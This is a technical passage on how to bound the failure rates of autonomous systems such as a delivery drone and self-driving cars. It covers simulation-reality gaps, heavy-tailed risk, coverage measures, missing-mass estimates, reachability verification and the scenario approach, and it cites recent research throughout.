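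The test is weakest when no failures have been observed, which is when safety engineers most need it. Suppose the drone makes 500 real landings and 2,000 simulated ones and never fails. The estimated difference and its estimated standard deviation are both zero, so the simulator passes with even the smallest tolerance. But 500 landings without a failure are compatible with a real failure rate of up to 0.6%, six times the company's limit. Even a simulator that cannot produce a failure would pass. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that when failures are rare, a small real sample will usually contain none, and their normal approximation then breaks down. They regard a failed test as a useful warning, but say that trust in a simulator also requires evidence about its physical models and how its developers built it.

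About 3,000 real landings without a failure would reduce the uncertainty to the drone's limit of 0.1%, but with that many the company would no longer need the simulator to support its claim. Comparing near misses, as in the example, requires fewer flights, but a simulator can match the real rate of near misses and still get crashes wrong. Overall rates may also match even when the kinds of failure differ.

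Recent comparisons between simulation and reality give mixed results. *FlightDiffusion* (2025) reports on a drone that flew nine manoeuvres, including landing, 20 times each in simulation and 20 times each in reality. It succeeded in 62.8% of simulated runs and 61.7% of real ones, rates the paper describes as statistically equivalent. But with 180 runs of each kind, the true difference could be nearly 10 percentage points in either direction, almost a hundred times the delivery drone's limit. The result is encouraging for a drone that fails more than a third of the time, but an assessor can learn little from it about failures at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

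*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) compared individual failures in simulation and in the field. Field tests reproduced four of the six faults that simulation had found in the control software of small drones. The simulator differed from reality on the other two, which involved the drone's response to a boundary it must not cross and its emergency behaviour. This comparison can reveal false alarms, but it cannot show how many real faults the simulator missed, which is what matters when no failures have been observed.

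*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) investigates the source of such differences. It compares matching tests of a small model car in pure simulation, with the physical car receiving simulated sensor data, with virtual obstacles inserted into the car's real sensor data, and entirely in the real world. Pure simulation understated how much the car's behaviour varied in reality. Differences in what the sensors perceived affected behaviour more than differences in how the car moved. Only the tests with virtual obstacles in real sensor data reproduced the failures of the real system. For the drone company, this suggests flying the real drone over an empty field and inserting virtual washing lines into its sensor data.

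The software can also change between simulation and deployment. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reported that a trained model may behave differently once it is converted to run on a vehicle's more limited computer, where delays matter. The company should therefore run its simulated tests with the final software on the drone's own processor.

Correcting the bound for such gaps is hard. In a 2026 survey of 235 studies of the gap in automated driving, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that only 61 measured more than one of its main aspects, such as perception, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. They also warn that even those measurements do not establish which differences change a test's verdict.

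### Many causes, each of them rare

A simulator can contain only the hazards its developers thought of. How much this matters depends on whether the remaining risk comes from a few causes or a great many. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two self-driving cars, each of which meets a dangerous surprise once in a million miles on average. The first car has 100 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, each one appears about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second car has 100,000 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing reveals only about 1% of them. After the engineers fix those, the car still meets a surprise about every 1.01 million miles.

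In the second pattern, which statisticians call a heavy tail, very many events that are each too rare to expect in testing together make up a large share of the risk. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that many of these events are unusual combinations of ordinary things. For example, a person with a hand on a fixed stop sign may be waiting to cross the road, while a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole wants the car to stay where it is. Training data can contain many people, poles and stop signs but no construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole.

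A heavy tail does not by itself invalidate the bound. If the drone's test landings are independent draws from real use, 3,000 without a failure limit the total failure probability to 0.1%, whether failures come from one cause or a million. The bound can fail when the tests leave out some causes. Suppose the drone has 20,000 possible causes of failure, each of which occurs once in 10 million landings. Together they make it fail in 1 landing in 500, twice the permitted rate. A test of 3,000 landings drawn from real use would have only a 0.25% chance of showing no failures, but if the simulator includes just a tenth of the causes, that chance rises to 55%. The company could not fix this by adding a few missing causes to the simulator, because each contributes almost nothing to the failure rate.

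Repairs have the same limitation. Removing one of the 20,000 causes after a test reveals it barely changes the failure rate, which supports Littlewood and Wright's refusal to give credit for a repair. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. Rerunning the same tests after each repair adds another problem. As Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out, a system debugged until it passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find. After a repair, the company therefore needs to test the system on newly drawn landings as well as the old ones.

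A heavy tail also makes a clean record a poor predictor of failures in a larger operation. A cause that occurs once in 100,000 landings has a 3% chance of appearing in 3,000 tests, but the fleet, at 3,000 landings a day, will encounter it about once a month. Expanding into new towns can also introduce causes that were absent from the old ones. Koopman attributes the growing number of reported robotaxi problems to this kind of exposure, as companies add vehicles, miles and cities.

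Whether the tail is heavy is an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark after the claim in his 2018 slides. One clue is how often the same cause recurs. Nearly every failure in the first car's billion miles has a cause that the engineers have already seen, while about 990 of the 1,000 failures in the second car's billion miles have a cause that appears only once. The drone's record contains no failures to compare, so the company has to look for repetition in something else, such as the kinds of situation the drone has met.

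## Measuring how much of the disturbance space has been tested

A coverage measure quantifies the variety of situations that the drone encountered in its 3,000 landings. Corso and colleagues recommend coverage when no trustworthy operational profile exists, as in a region with no wind records, or when failures are too rare for random sampling to find, as with a threshold of 10⁻⁹. In either case, testing can end when coverage is close to 1.

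### Large gaps and uneven spacing

Suppose that only the gust speed varies, between 0 and 10 metres per second, and that the company runs five landings at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. No possible gust is then more than 1 m/s from a tested one. If the five landings are at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 instead, a gust of 10 m/s is 5 m/s from the nearest test. The largest such distance is called the dispersion:

dispersion = max over x of (distance from x to the nearest test)

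With several parameters, dispersion is the radius of the largest test-free ball centred in the disturbance space. Calculating it requires no probabilities, but it does require a distance between disturbances, so the tester has to decide how much extra rain is equivalent to 1 m/s of extra wind.

Dispersion depends entirely on the worst gap, and it is hard to compute when there are many parameters. Corso and colleagues describe a milder version that averages over a grid. The tester lays n grid points over the space at spacing δ and measures the distance d_j from each one to the nearest test:

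coverage = 1 − (1/n) × Σ min(d_j, δ)/δ

The result depends on the grid spacing. With grid points every 2 m/s, both sets of five landings score 50%, even though the second leaves the upper half of the range untested. With grid points every 2.5 m/s, the evenly spaced set scores 76% and the second scores 48%.

Star discrepancy measures uneven spacing. For any region B of the space, the discrepancy is the mismatch between the region's share of the tests and its share of the volume:

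D(B) = |tests in B / all tests − volume of B / total volume|

The star discrepancy is the largest value of D(B) over all boxes that start at the lowest value of every parameter, and the coverage is 1 minus the star discrepancy. For gust speed alone, the boxes are ranges that start at 0. The range from 0 to 5 contains all the landings at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 but only half the volume, so the star discrepancy is 0.5. For the evenly spaced landings, it is 0.1.

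Corso and colleagues print the formula without the absolute value that Dang (2018) includes, and they take the maximum over all possible subregions. Without the absolute value, landings at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 would have a star discrepancy of zero, because no range starting at 0 contains more than its share of them. That is the best possible score, even though no gust below 6 was tested. If B could have any shape, a tester could draw a tiny patch around each test. Together the patches would contain all the tests and almost none of the volume, so every finite set of tests would get the worst possible score.

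The next table adds two plans that vary both gust speed and rain, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Lower figures are better in both columns.

| Tests | Dispersion | Star discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Gusts of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Gusts of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| Gusts and rain: one test in the middle of each quarter of the square | 3.5 | 0.44 |
| Gusts and rain: four evenly spaced tests along the diagonal | 7.3 | 0.36 |

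The two measures rank the last two plans in opposite order. Tests along the diagonal never combine strong gusts with light rain, or weak gusts with heavy rain, which leaves two large gaps and makes the dispersion high. Their star discrepancy is nevertheless lower, because every box used to calculate it starts in the calm, dry corner and none isolates either of the empty corners. A tester should therefore locate the largest gap as well as score the plan.

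Neither measure helps much when a disturbance is a long sequence, such as 20 seconds of changing wind, because 3,000 landings can include only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns.

### Coverage of the states a system reaches

Many different wind patterns leave the drone at much the same position and speed, so for long runs Corso and colleagues suggest measuring coverage over the system's states instead of its disturbances. The drone's state might consist of its height, sideways drift, speed and tilt. Testers can apply dispersion and star discrepancy to these states. Researchers first used both measures this way with an algorithm called the rapidly exploring random tree, which stores the states that the simulator has reached and keeps extending the tree from them into unexplored parts of the space.

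However, the system cannot reach every state. If the drone's controller never lets it descend faster than 2 m/s, there may be no disturbance the company can simulate that would make it descend at 10 m/s just above the ground. If only a fifth of the state space is reachable, coverage will never rise much above 20%, and a test that stops only at 100% coverage will never end.

Esposito, Kim and Kumar, in *Adaptive RRTs for Validating Hybrid Robotic Control Systems*, dealt with this by also measuring growth, the increase in coverage per added point:

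g = ΔC / Δ|V|

where C is the coverage and |V| is the number of points in the tree. Suppose the drone's first 1,000 points bring coverage to 12%, the next 1,000 to 17% and the next 1,000 to 17.2%. Growth has fallen from 12 percentage points per thousand to 0.2. If the company had set a minimum of 0.5, it would now stop, although most of the state space is still empty.

Low growth can also mean the search is stuck. The drone may be able to reach a dangerous state only through a precise series of gusts that the tree has not found. Esposito and colleagues reduced this risk by growing several trees, one for each choice of the parameters that stay fixed during a run. For the drone, one tree might have a 1 kg parcel and another a 2 kg parcel. Their method gives more computing time to some trees than to others, and starts new ones when the existing trees grow too slowly. They demonstrated it on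 control systems for flying robots.

### Bins and combinations of conditions

Engineers who test cars usually describe coverage in terms of situations a driver would recognise. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) distinguishes scenario coverage, which concerns how events unfold over time, from situation coverage, which concerns the conditions inside and outside the vehicle and how often each has occurred. Requirements coverage counts how many of the system's requirements the tests have exercised.

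Testers calculate scenario coverage by dividing each parameter of the operational design domain into bins, such as light, moderate and heavy rain, and counting the bins that contain a test. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) does this for five parameters of encounters between a car and vulnerable road users, and gives more weight to the combinations that matter most for safety. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) uses a tree of driving conditions to sort recorded drives into classes, so testers can see which classes are missing.

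Testing every combination is rarely possible. If the drone company describes a landing with twelve parameters and gives each one ten values, there are 10¹² combinations. At a million simulated landings a day, testing them all would take about 2,700 years. Combinatorial testing requires only that every combination of values for any two parameters, or any three, appears in at least one run. Each run covers 66 pairs of values, so testing all pairs takes far fewer runs. The last column of the table assumes that each run picks every value at random with equal probability.

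| Values combined | Number of combinations | Lower limit on the runs needed | Share covered by 3,000 random runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at a time | 6,600 | 100 | over 99.99% |
| Three at a time | 220,000 | 1,000 | 95% |
| Four at a time | 4.95 million | 10,000 | 26% |
| All twelve | 10¹² | 10¹² | 0.0000003% |

Testing combinations of two or three conditions makes sense if most failures need only a few conditions to coincide. Even a complete test of all triples can miss a fault that appears only when a heavy parcel, a wet lidar, a low sun and a gust from behind occur together.

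In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) combine several of these requirements. Their test set must include every tracked bin, the bin edges, all combinations of two or three influential parameters and every known type of malfunction. They applied the approach to a car that must steer around a truck blocking a T-junction. In the main part of the study, they simulated all 1,165 feasible combinations of 43 car speeds and 46 times to collision. They describe this as 100% coverage of the parameter space, compared with 1% or less for scenarios that engineers pick by hand.

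The 100% refers to a grid that Arab and colleagues chose. The truck always moved at 10 km/h, and the main grid included only a dry road. They also show that a coarse grid of 25 simulations misplaced the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions by up to half a second, or about 7 metres at 50 km/h.

### Estimating what has not been seen

A list of bins cannot include a kind of situation that nobody thought of, but statisticians can estimate how common such situations are from a record of random tests, using the Good–Turing estimate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines this estimate as the share of observations whose type occurred exactly once. This share estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next observation will be of a type not yet seen.

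Suppose the drone company sorts its 3,000 landings by wind, rain, light, garden size and nearest obstacle, and finds 240 types.

| How often the type occurred | Types | Landings |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 60 | 60 |
| Twice | 25 | 50 |
| 3 to 10 times | 45 | 250 |
| More than 10 times | 110 | 2,640 |
| Total | 240 | 3,000 |

The estimate is 60/3,000, or 2%, because 60 of the 3,000 landings are of a type that does not appear among the other 2,999. Each of these would have been of an untested type if it had come after all the others, and the next landing should be of an untested type about as often. A fleet making 3,000 landings a day would make about 60 landings of untested types on its first day.

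The estimate becomes more accurate as the record grows. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's average squared error after n landings is about 0.61/n in the worst case. For 3,000 landings, that worst case is a typical error of 1.4 percentage points, though with only 60 one-off types the error will usually be much smaller.

Even if the drone never fails in a familiar type of landing, it must handle at least 95% of landings of new types to stay within its limit of 1 failure in 1,000. The 60 one-off landings are rough evidence of whether it can, since each was the only one of its type in the record. None failed, so by the rule of three the failure probability in such landings is below about 5%. Multiplying this by the 2% of landings that are of new types gives 0.1%, the same bound that the zero-failure formula gives for the whole record.

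The same method can estimate how often the system will meet types with too few tests, as well as those with none. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains that Good and Turing's result applies to types seen any number of times. The chance that the next landing is of a type seen exactly once is about 2 × 25/3,000, or 1.7%. If the company wants at least two tests of every type, about 3.7% of future landings will be of types that don't meet that minimum. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) builds a measure of this kind for machine-learning systems and applies it to edge sensing, in which small devices process sensor data locally. The minimum number of examples per state can then determine when the system should decline to answer.

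For highway driving, *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses a related calculation, the coupon collector's problem, to estimate how many recorded scenarios a dataset needs before it probably contains every category above a given frequency. For the drone, 3,000 random landings are enough, at 95% confidence, to include any one type that makes up 0.1% of real landings, or all types that each make up more than about 0.3%. The calculation doesn't estimate the combined share of rarer types, which could be much of the drone's operation if the distribution has a heavy tail, so the Good–Turing estimate is a useful complement.

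Both methods describe only the source of the sample. If the simulator can generate just 240 types of landing, every type will eventually appear more than once and the estimate will fall to zero, even if real gardens contain cables that the simulator lacks. The estimate also depends on how the company classifies landings. If it recorded the wind to six decimal places, every landing would be unique and the missing mass would be 100%, whereas with a single type called "landing" the missing mass would be zero.

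### The dispute over coverage and risk

The objection that full coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown is well known in software engineering, according to Zhao and colleagues, who trace it to Hamlet and Taylor's 1990 article *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*. Suppose the drone company defines 100 bins and runs one clean landing in each. Coverage is 100%, but a drone that fails in 3% of landings in every bin would have a 5% chance of producing the same record. Thirty clean landings in each bin would be 30 times stronger evidence, but coverage would still be 100%.

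Arab and colleagues' study has this weakness. By their own formula, estimating a bin's success rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires 738 independent tests, but their main grid has one simulation per combination. Steering avoided a collision in 81% of the combinations. The share of real emergencies in which it would do so could be higher or lower, depending on how often each speed and time to collision occurs.

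Zhao and colleagues also object that testers divide continuous parameters into arbitrary bins. If the company divides gusts of 0 to 15 m/s into three equal bins and tests at 2, 7 and 12, coverage is 100%. With fifteen bins, the same tests cover 20%. If the drone fails only between 13 and 14 m/s, the tests would find no failures despite full coverage under the first scheme. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a similar complaint, that methods based on bins or combinations provide no systematic way to decide what coverage is meaningful. One response is to set the boundaries with a statistical model. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, GUARD, that divides the space without fixed bins by predicting how the system will behave between tests, so the method depends on the quality of those predictions.

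Random testing can also leave gaps, which coverage measures can reveal. If strong gusts and heavy rain each occur in 1% of landings, independently of each other, they coincide once in 10,000 landings, and 3,000 random landings have a 74% chance of never including both. A table of pairs of conditions would show that this combination is untested, and the company could then test it with a few dozen directed runs. If the drone always fails in that combination, these failures use only a tenth of the permitted failure probability, but the fleet would have a failed landing about every three days. In a region where the combination is ten times as common, they would use the whole limit. Arab and colleagues' finer grid also revealed a narrow set of conditions, 1.9% of the cells, in which the car could not avoid the collision but could still reduce its force. A random choice of 25 cells would have included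 at least one of these about 38% of the time.

Bins can yield a risk estimate if the tester weights them by the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues write the failure probability as

P(fail) = Σ (failure probability in bin i) × (share of real use in bin i)

Suppose an earlier version of the drone's software made 1,000 landings in each of three bins.

| Conditions | Share of real landings | Failures in 1,000 tests | Contribution to failure probability |
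|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Strong gusts, little or no rain | 18% | 2 | 0.036% |
| Strong gusts and heavy rain | 2% | 30 | 0.060% |

The estimate is 0.096%, or about 1 in 1,040, whereas 1.1% of the tests failed. The calculation is sound only if the bins' assumed shares of real landings are right, every bin that occurs in real use has enough tests, and the test landings within each bin resemble real ones. If the company searched for the worst gusts within a bin, it would first have to correct for that search. Spreading tests evenly also gives a weaker bound when nothing fails. If all 3,000 landings had succeeded, Bishop and Povyakalo's worst-case bound would have been 3 × 0.8/1,000, or 0.24%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 landings in realistic proportions.

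### Automatic labels, stopping rules and risk-weighted selection

Calculating coverage from real driving requires labels for what each recording contains. Yildiz and colleagues estimate that a human annotator needs 10 to 15 minutes per scene. They searched 90,000 scenes from a fleet of autonomous vehicles, each 5 to 15 seconds long, for 68 types of conflict taken from a large American study of everyday driving. A mostly automated tool designed by experts labelled 10,000 scenes. The team used these labels to train a model that interprets images and text, which then labelled the other 80,000. They trained SCOUT, a much smaller model that uses sensor data the vehicle has already processed, on those labels.

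On 2,000 held-out scenes, SCOUT achieved an average F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the larger model. F1 combines the share of reported conflicts that are real with the share of real conflicts that the model detects, and a perfect score is 1. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene instead of 69.4, so labeling 90,000 scenes on one processor would take about eight days instead of 72.

This accuracy is probably good enough to show which common conflicts a dataset contains, but a few wrong labels can hide the absence of a rare one. If SCOUT wrongly reported a type of conflict in 1 scene in 1,000, a fleet that had never encountered that type would seem to have 90 examples. Yildiz and colleagues report accuracy for four broad groups of conflicts, so the error rate for any one rare type is unknown. People should therefore check the recordings in every bin that contains only a few scenes.

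Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose a rule for when to stop testing in simulators that use AI to generate traffic and make it respond to the vehicle. Such a simulator may not produce what the tester requested. If the tester asks for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and gets cars in daylight, the run should not count towards the requested bin. Of 360 runs that the team requested from one such simulator, 304 were complete and 56 only partial. WM-Cov counts a bin as covered only if a plausible run actually took place in it. Testing may stop when, over a recent window of runs,

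- coverage has grown by less than a set amount,
- fewer than a set number of new kinds of failure have appeared, and
- the uncertainty interval for the failure probability is narrower than a set width.

The rule also requires that few runs are simulator errors and that no required bin is empty. In an experiment with an artificial mixture of good and bad runs, WM-Cov reached its stopping point after 66 runs, compared with 109 for a method that chose runs only to increase coverage, though the latter ended with higher coverage. In another test, Cui and colleagues chose 100 runs from 1,219 simulated events, of which 690 were errors of the simulator:

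| How the 100 runs were chosen | Coverage | Genuine failures | Simulator errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| For coverage only | 24% | 17 | 58 |
| For risk only | 9% | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov | 23% | 99 | 0 |

WM-Cov's selection score already penalises runs labelled as simulator errors, so the absence of such errors is less impressive than it would otherwise be. The labels are also uncertain. In an audit of 141 runs, exact agreement was only 41% and Cohen's kappa was 0.281, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the disagreements were about whether a failure duplicated an earlier one, and the audit identified the simulator errors correctly.

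The experiment that stopped after 66 runs used the conditions on coverage, new failures and simulator errors, but not the one on uncertainty, which matters most for the drone. A system that never fails produces no new kinds of failure, and its coverage may level off early. Only the width of the interval then limits the failure probability, and the drone would still need about 3,000 clean landings, with disturbances in realistic proportions, to bring that limit below 0.1%. Because the rule checks the interval repeatedly, the interval should also come from a method that allows for repeated checks, such as the betting test.

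Risk-weighted selection is meant for companies that can closely examine only part of their data. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, Hüger (2026) asked a language model for conditions in which a camera might miss pedestrians, and after a manual review kept six, including darkness, glare and pedestrians partly hidden by vehicles. Each condition was weighted by its danger, its frequency, how hard it is to detect and how likely people are to trust the system too much. Hüger then scored 1,000 images from a public driving dataset and selected the 200 highest-scoring ones. In 98.5% of these, a small pedestrian detector missed at least one person in a risky condition, compared with 34.0% of 200 random images.

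Most of that increase follows from the definition of the measure. A missed pedestrian counts only if the image belongs to one of the six conditions, and 634 of the 1,000 images belong to none. A random selection could therefore score only about 37% on average, even if the detector missed someone in every image. The detector missed a larger share of the pedestrians in the random images (95.5%) than in the selected ones (87.3%). Hüger also used a detector's output to identify small, hidden and crowded pedestrians, so an image in which it detected nobody could not qualify under those conditions.

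Hüger's reporting rule is more useful than the headline figure. It requires testers to state, alongside their results, which risky conditions have too little evidence. The 1,000 images included only two taken at night and three with glare, and none of the glare images was among the 200 selected, so the experiment could provide almost no evidence about either condition. Under the same rule, the drone company would report its 3,000 clean landings along with how many took place in strong gusts, how many in heavy rain, and the fact that no garden had a cable across it.

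## When a finite set of tests can cover every disturbance

A high coverage score does not show how the drone will behave under disturbances that were not tested. Tests can rule out failure for every disturbance only when there are few enough disturbances to test them all, or when the tester knows how fast the outcome can change from one disturbance to the next.

Suppose the company's simulator lets the wind change only every four seconds and take only five strengths. A 20-second landing then has 5⁵, or 3,125, possible wind patterns, and the company can run every one. If nothing else varies and no run fails, the drone cannot fail in that simulator. This conclusion needs no operational profile or confidence level. But if the wind can change every second, there are about 95 trillion patterns, and real gusts can have any strength, not just one of these five. Corso and colleagues note that proving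 the absence of failures in a black-box system may take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples.

### The covering argument

To draw conclusions about untested gusts, the company needs a limit on how much a small change in the disturbance can change the result. Let ρ(x) be the robustness of the run with disturbance x. Suppose the company knows a number L, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant, such that for any two disturbances

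|ρ(x) − ρ(x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Suppose also that every test has robustness at least m, and that no disturbance is further than r from the nearest test, so r is the dispersion of the tests. Moving from a test to any disturbance near it can then lower the robustness by at most L × r, which gives

ρ(x) ≥ m − L × r

If r is less than m/L, the right-hand side is positive, and no disturbance in the space causes a failure.

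For example, let gusts range from 0 to 10 metres per second, and let the robustness be the drone's smallest clearance from any obstacle, in metres. The company tests gusts of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 m/s, so r is 1. Suppose an extra 1 m/s of gust changes the clearance by at most 0.3 metres, and the smallest clearance in the five tests is 0.4 metres. Then r has to be below 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33, so the five tests are enough. The drone keeps at least 0.1 metres of clearance at every gust speed in the range.

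If the smallest clearance had been 0.2 metres, r would have to be below 0.67. That takes at least eight evenly spaced tests, all with at least 0.2 metres of clearance. Uneven spacing can reduce the number of tests, because a landing with more clearance covers a wider range of gusts. For example, a landing with 1.2 metres of clearance rules out failure for all gusts that differ from the tested one by less than 4 m/s.

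The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters that vary. Suppose each parameter is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the distance between two disturbances is their largest difference in any one parameter, and the required r is 0.05. With one parameter, each test covers an interval of length 0.1, so ten tests are enough. With two, each test covers a square of side 0.1, so 100 are enough. With d parameters, each test covers 0.1ᵈ of the volume, so the number needed is 10ᵈ. The drone's 3,000 landings would be enough for three parameters but not for four. If the wind has a separate strength in each of 20 seconds, d is 20, and a simulator that completed a billion landings a second would need about 3,200 years to run all the tests.

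Differences can also grow during a run. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study how many random start states a tester must simulate to map every state that a system can reach at time T, to within a distance r. In their model L is a rate per second, and a small gap between two runs can widen by a factor of up to e^(LT). The number of simulations needed grows roughly as

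(e^(LT)/r)ⁿ

where n is the number of variables that describe the system's state. They prove that no method based on independent random samples can avoid this growth in the worst case. Suppose gaps can widen about sevenfold (LT = 2) and r is a tenth of the radius of the set of start states. By their formula, a method that is to succeed 95% of the time on every such system needs at least 58,000 simulations with three state variables and 2.9 billion with six. In experiments with a simulated robot arm, choosing the start states deliberately made better use of the samples, but accuracy still deteriorated as the number of dimensions rose.

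### Turning each run into a tube

Simulation-driven verification applies the covering argument to whole trajectories. It uses a discrepancy function, which limits how far apart two runs are at time t, given how far apart they started. *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation* (2015) gives the simplest one. If the equations of motion have Lipschitz constant L, the gap at time t is at most the initial gap × e^(Lt).

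*Verifying nonlinear analog and mixed-signal circuits with inputs* (2018) describes the procedure:

1. Cover the set of start states with small balls and simulate one run from the centre of each.
2. Widen each simulated path by the discrepancy function. The resulting tube contains every run that starts in that ball.
3. If the tube never touches an unsafe state, the whole ball is safe. If a section of the tube lies entirely inside the unsafe region, the system is unsafe.
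4. If the tube only partly overlaps the unsafe region, replace the ball with smaller ones, which give narrower tubes, and repeat.

How useful the method is depends on the discrepancy function. Suppose each ball has a radius of 10 centimetres and L is 0.5 per second. The tube's radius is 74 centimetres after 4 seconds and 2.2 kilometres after 20, which is far too wide to verify a landing in a garden. But a working controller steers the drone back towards its planned path. If the company can show that gaps shrink in proportion to e^(−0.1t), the tube's radius falls to 1.4 centimetres by the end of the landing, and a few runs could verify many start positions.

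Early versions of the method required the user to supply this function. *Model Checking Tap Withdrawal in C. Elegans* (2015), which analyses a model of a worm's reflex, notes that finding such a function may be a barrier to verifying large models.

### Calculating every outcome at once

Reachability analysis can check safety without individual runs. The software starts from the set of all initial states and calculates, in short time steps, a set containing every state the system could be in under any permitted disturbance. Exact sets are usually too hard to compute, so the tools use slightly larger ones. If these contain no unsafe states, the system is safe. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the unsafe states may be ones the system can't reach. Model checking works similarly for systems with discrete states, such as a drone's flight modes, by following every possible transition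 between them.

ARCH, a verification workshop, runs a yearly competition that shows what size of system these tools can handle. Three of its 2026 reports, all titled *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, cover linear systems (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026), nonlinear systems (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) and systems controlled by neural networks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026).

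| Model | State variables | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading through a block (linear) | 125,000 | One tool verified it in 1,193 seconds; no tool solved a version with a million variables |
| Car following a planned path in traffic (nonlinear) | 10 | Three of six tools verified it, in 32 to 573 seconds |
| Quadrotor with a neural-network controller | 12 | Two of four tools verified it, in 33 and 3,466 seconds |
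| Spacecraft docking with a neural-network controller | 4 | No tool verified it for the full set of start states |

The heat model is by far the largest, but its only uncertain quantity is the starting temperature of one heated region, which is between 0.9 and 1.1. Because the model is linear, every outcome lies between the outcomes for 0.9 and 1.1, so in principle two simulations would cover them all. Nonlinearity and the number of uncertain quantities matter more than the number of variables. The docking model has only four variables, but its speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the tools' failure to this nonlinear requirement.

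The quadrotor is the closest to the delivery drone. Its starting position and velocity are uncertain by 0.4 in each of six dimensions, and it must settle at a height of about 1 metre within 5 seconds. Two tools proved that it does, though the slower one had to divide the set of starting states into 1,024 parts. A third tool could prove it only for a set a hundredth as wide in each dimension. The model has no wind, obstacles or camera, and none of the competition's neural networks has more than a thousand neurons. These results suggest the company could verify a small controller that keeps the drone steady, but not a large network that recognises washing lines.

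### Covering most disturbances instead of all

The scenario approach makes a weaker claim that takes far fewer tests when many things vary. The company draws N disturbances at random from the operational profile and notes the lowest robustness among them. The chance that more than a share ε of disturbances would do worse than this is at most

(1 − ε)ᴺ

To see why, suppose we rank all possible landings by robustness and mark the worst 1 in 1,000 before testing. If at least one test falls in the marked group, at most 1 in 1,000 landings can do worse than the worst test. This bound can be wrong only if all N tests miss the group, which happens with probability at most 0.999ᴺ. This is the zero-failure formula with "falls in the worst 1 in 1,000" in place of "fails", so 2,995 tests again bring the probability below 5%.

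If every test had positive robustness, any landing that fails would do worse than the worst test, so the failure probability is also below ε with the same confidence. The scenario approach also bounds the probability of a landing with a smaller margin than any observed in the tests. If the smallest clearance in 3,000 landings was 0.4 metres, the company can say with 95% confidence that no more than 1 in 1,000 landings will come closer than that to an obstacle. It does not have to choose this distance beforehand.

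The earlier warning about the age-estimation software needs a qualification. Its developers chose the cut-off age after seeing the results, but the formula still covers a cut-off at the highest estimate for anyone under 18, because that estimate is the worst of 60 results. This holds provided the faces were a random sample and the developers adjusted nothing else to fit those faces.

Fitting more numbers to the results requires more tests. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) gives the general formula for convex problems, in which any locally best solution is the best overall. If the company fits the narrowest range that contains every sideways landing position, it adjusts two numbers, the range's left and right ends. It then needs 4,742 landings to claim that no more than 1 in 1,000 will fall outside, as many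 as a test that allows one failure. With three adjustable numbers it needs 6,294, as many as a test that allows two failures.

The number of random tests does not depend on how many things vary in the environment:

| Disturbance parameters | Tests to cover the space with r = 0.05 | Random tests for the scenario claim (ε = 0.001, 95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2,995 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2,995 |
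| 6 | 1 million | 2,995 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 2,995 |

The remaining 1 in 1,000 landings can still be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues point out that the states an estimate leaves out can have very little total probability and still include some far from any state it covers. The drone might clear the fence by 0.4 metres in its worst tested landing, while a rare gust would carry it through a window. Like the zero-failure formula, the scenario approach requires independent tests whose conditions occur in realistic proportions.

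Conformal prediction, a method for attaching error limits to the predictions of machine-learning systems, relies on the same ranking. If the 3,000 test landings and the next real one come from the same source, each of the 3,001 is equally likely to be the worst. The chance that the next landing does worse than every test is therefore at most 1 in 3,001, averaged over all the test series the company might have run. To make a claim about its own series with 95% confidence, the company must use the weaker limit of 1 in 1,000. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) proves that the common "split" form of conformal prediction is a case of the scenario approach in which the tester discards a set number of the worst results.

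The number of violations that the bound allows for must be set in advance. Dietrich and colleagues criticise an earlier paper for deriving the error rate from the number of violations observed in testing. Their correction makes the guarantee hold for every possible number of violations at once. For 3,000 landings without a violation, it raises the 95% upper bound on the error rate from 0.1% to 0.37%.

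### Unknown constants, simplified models and sudden switches

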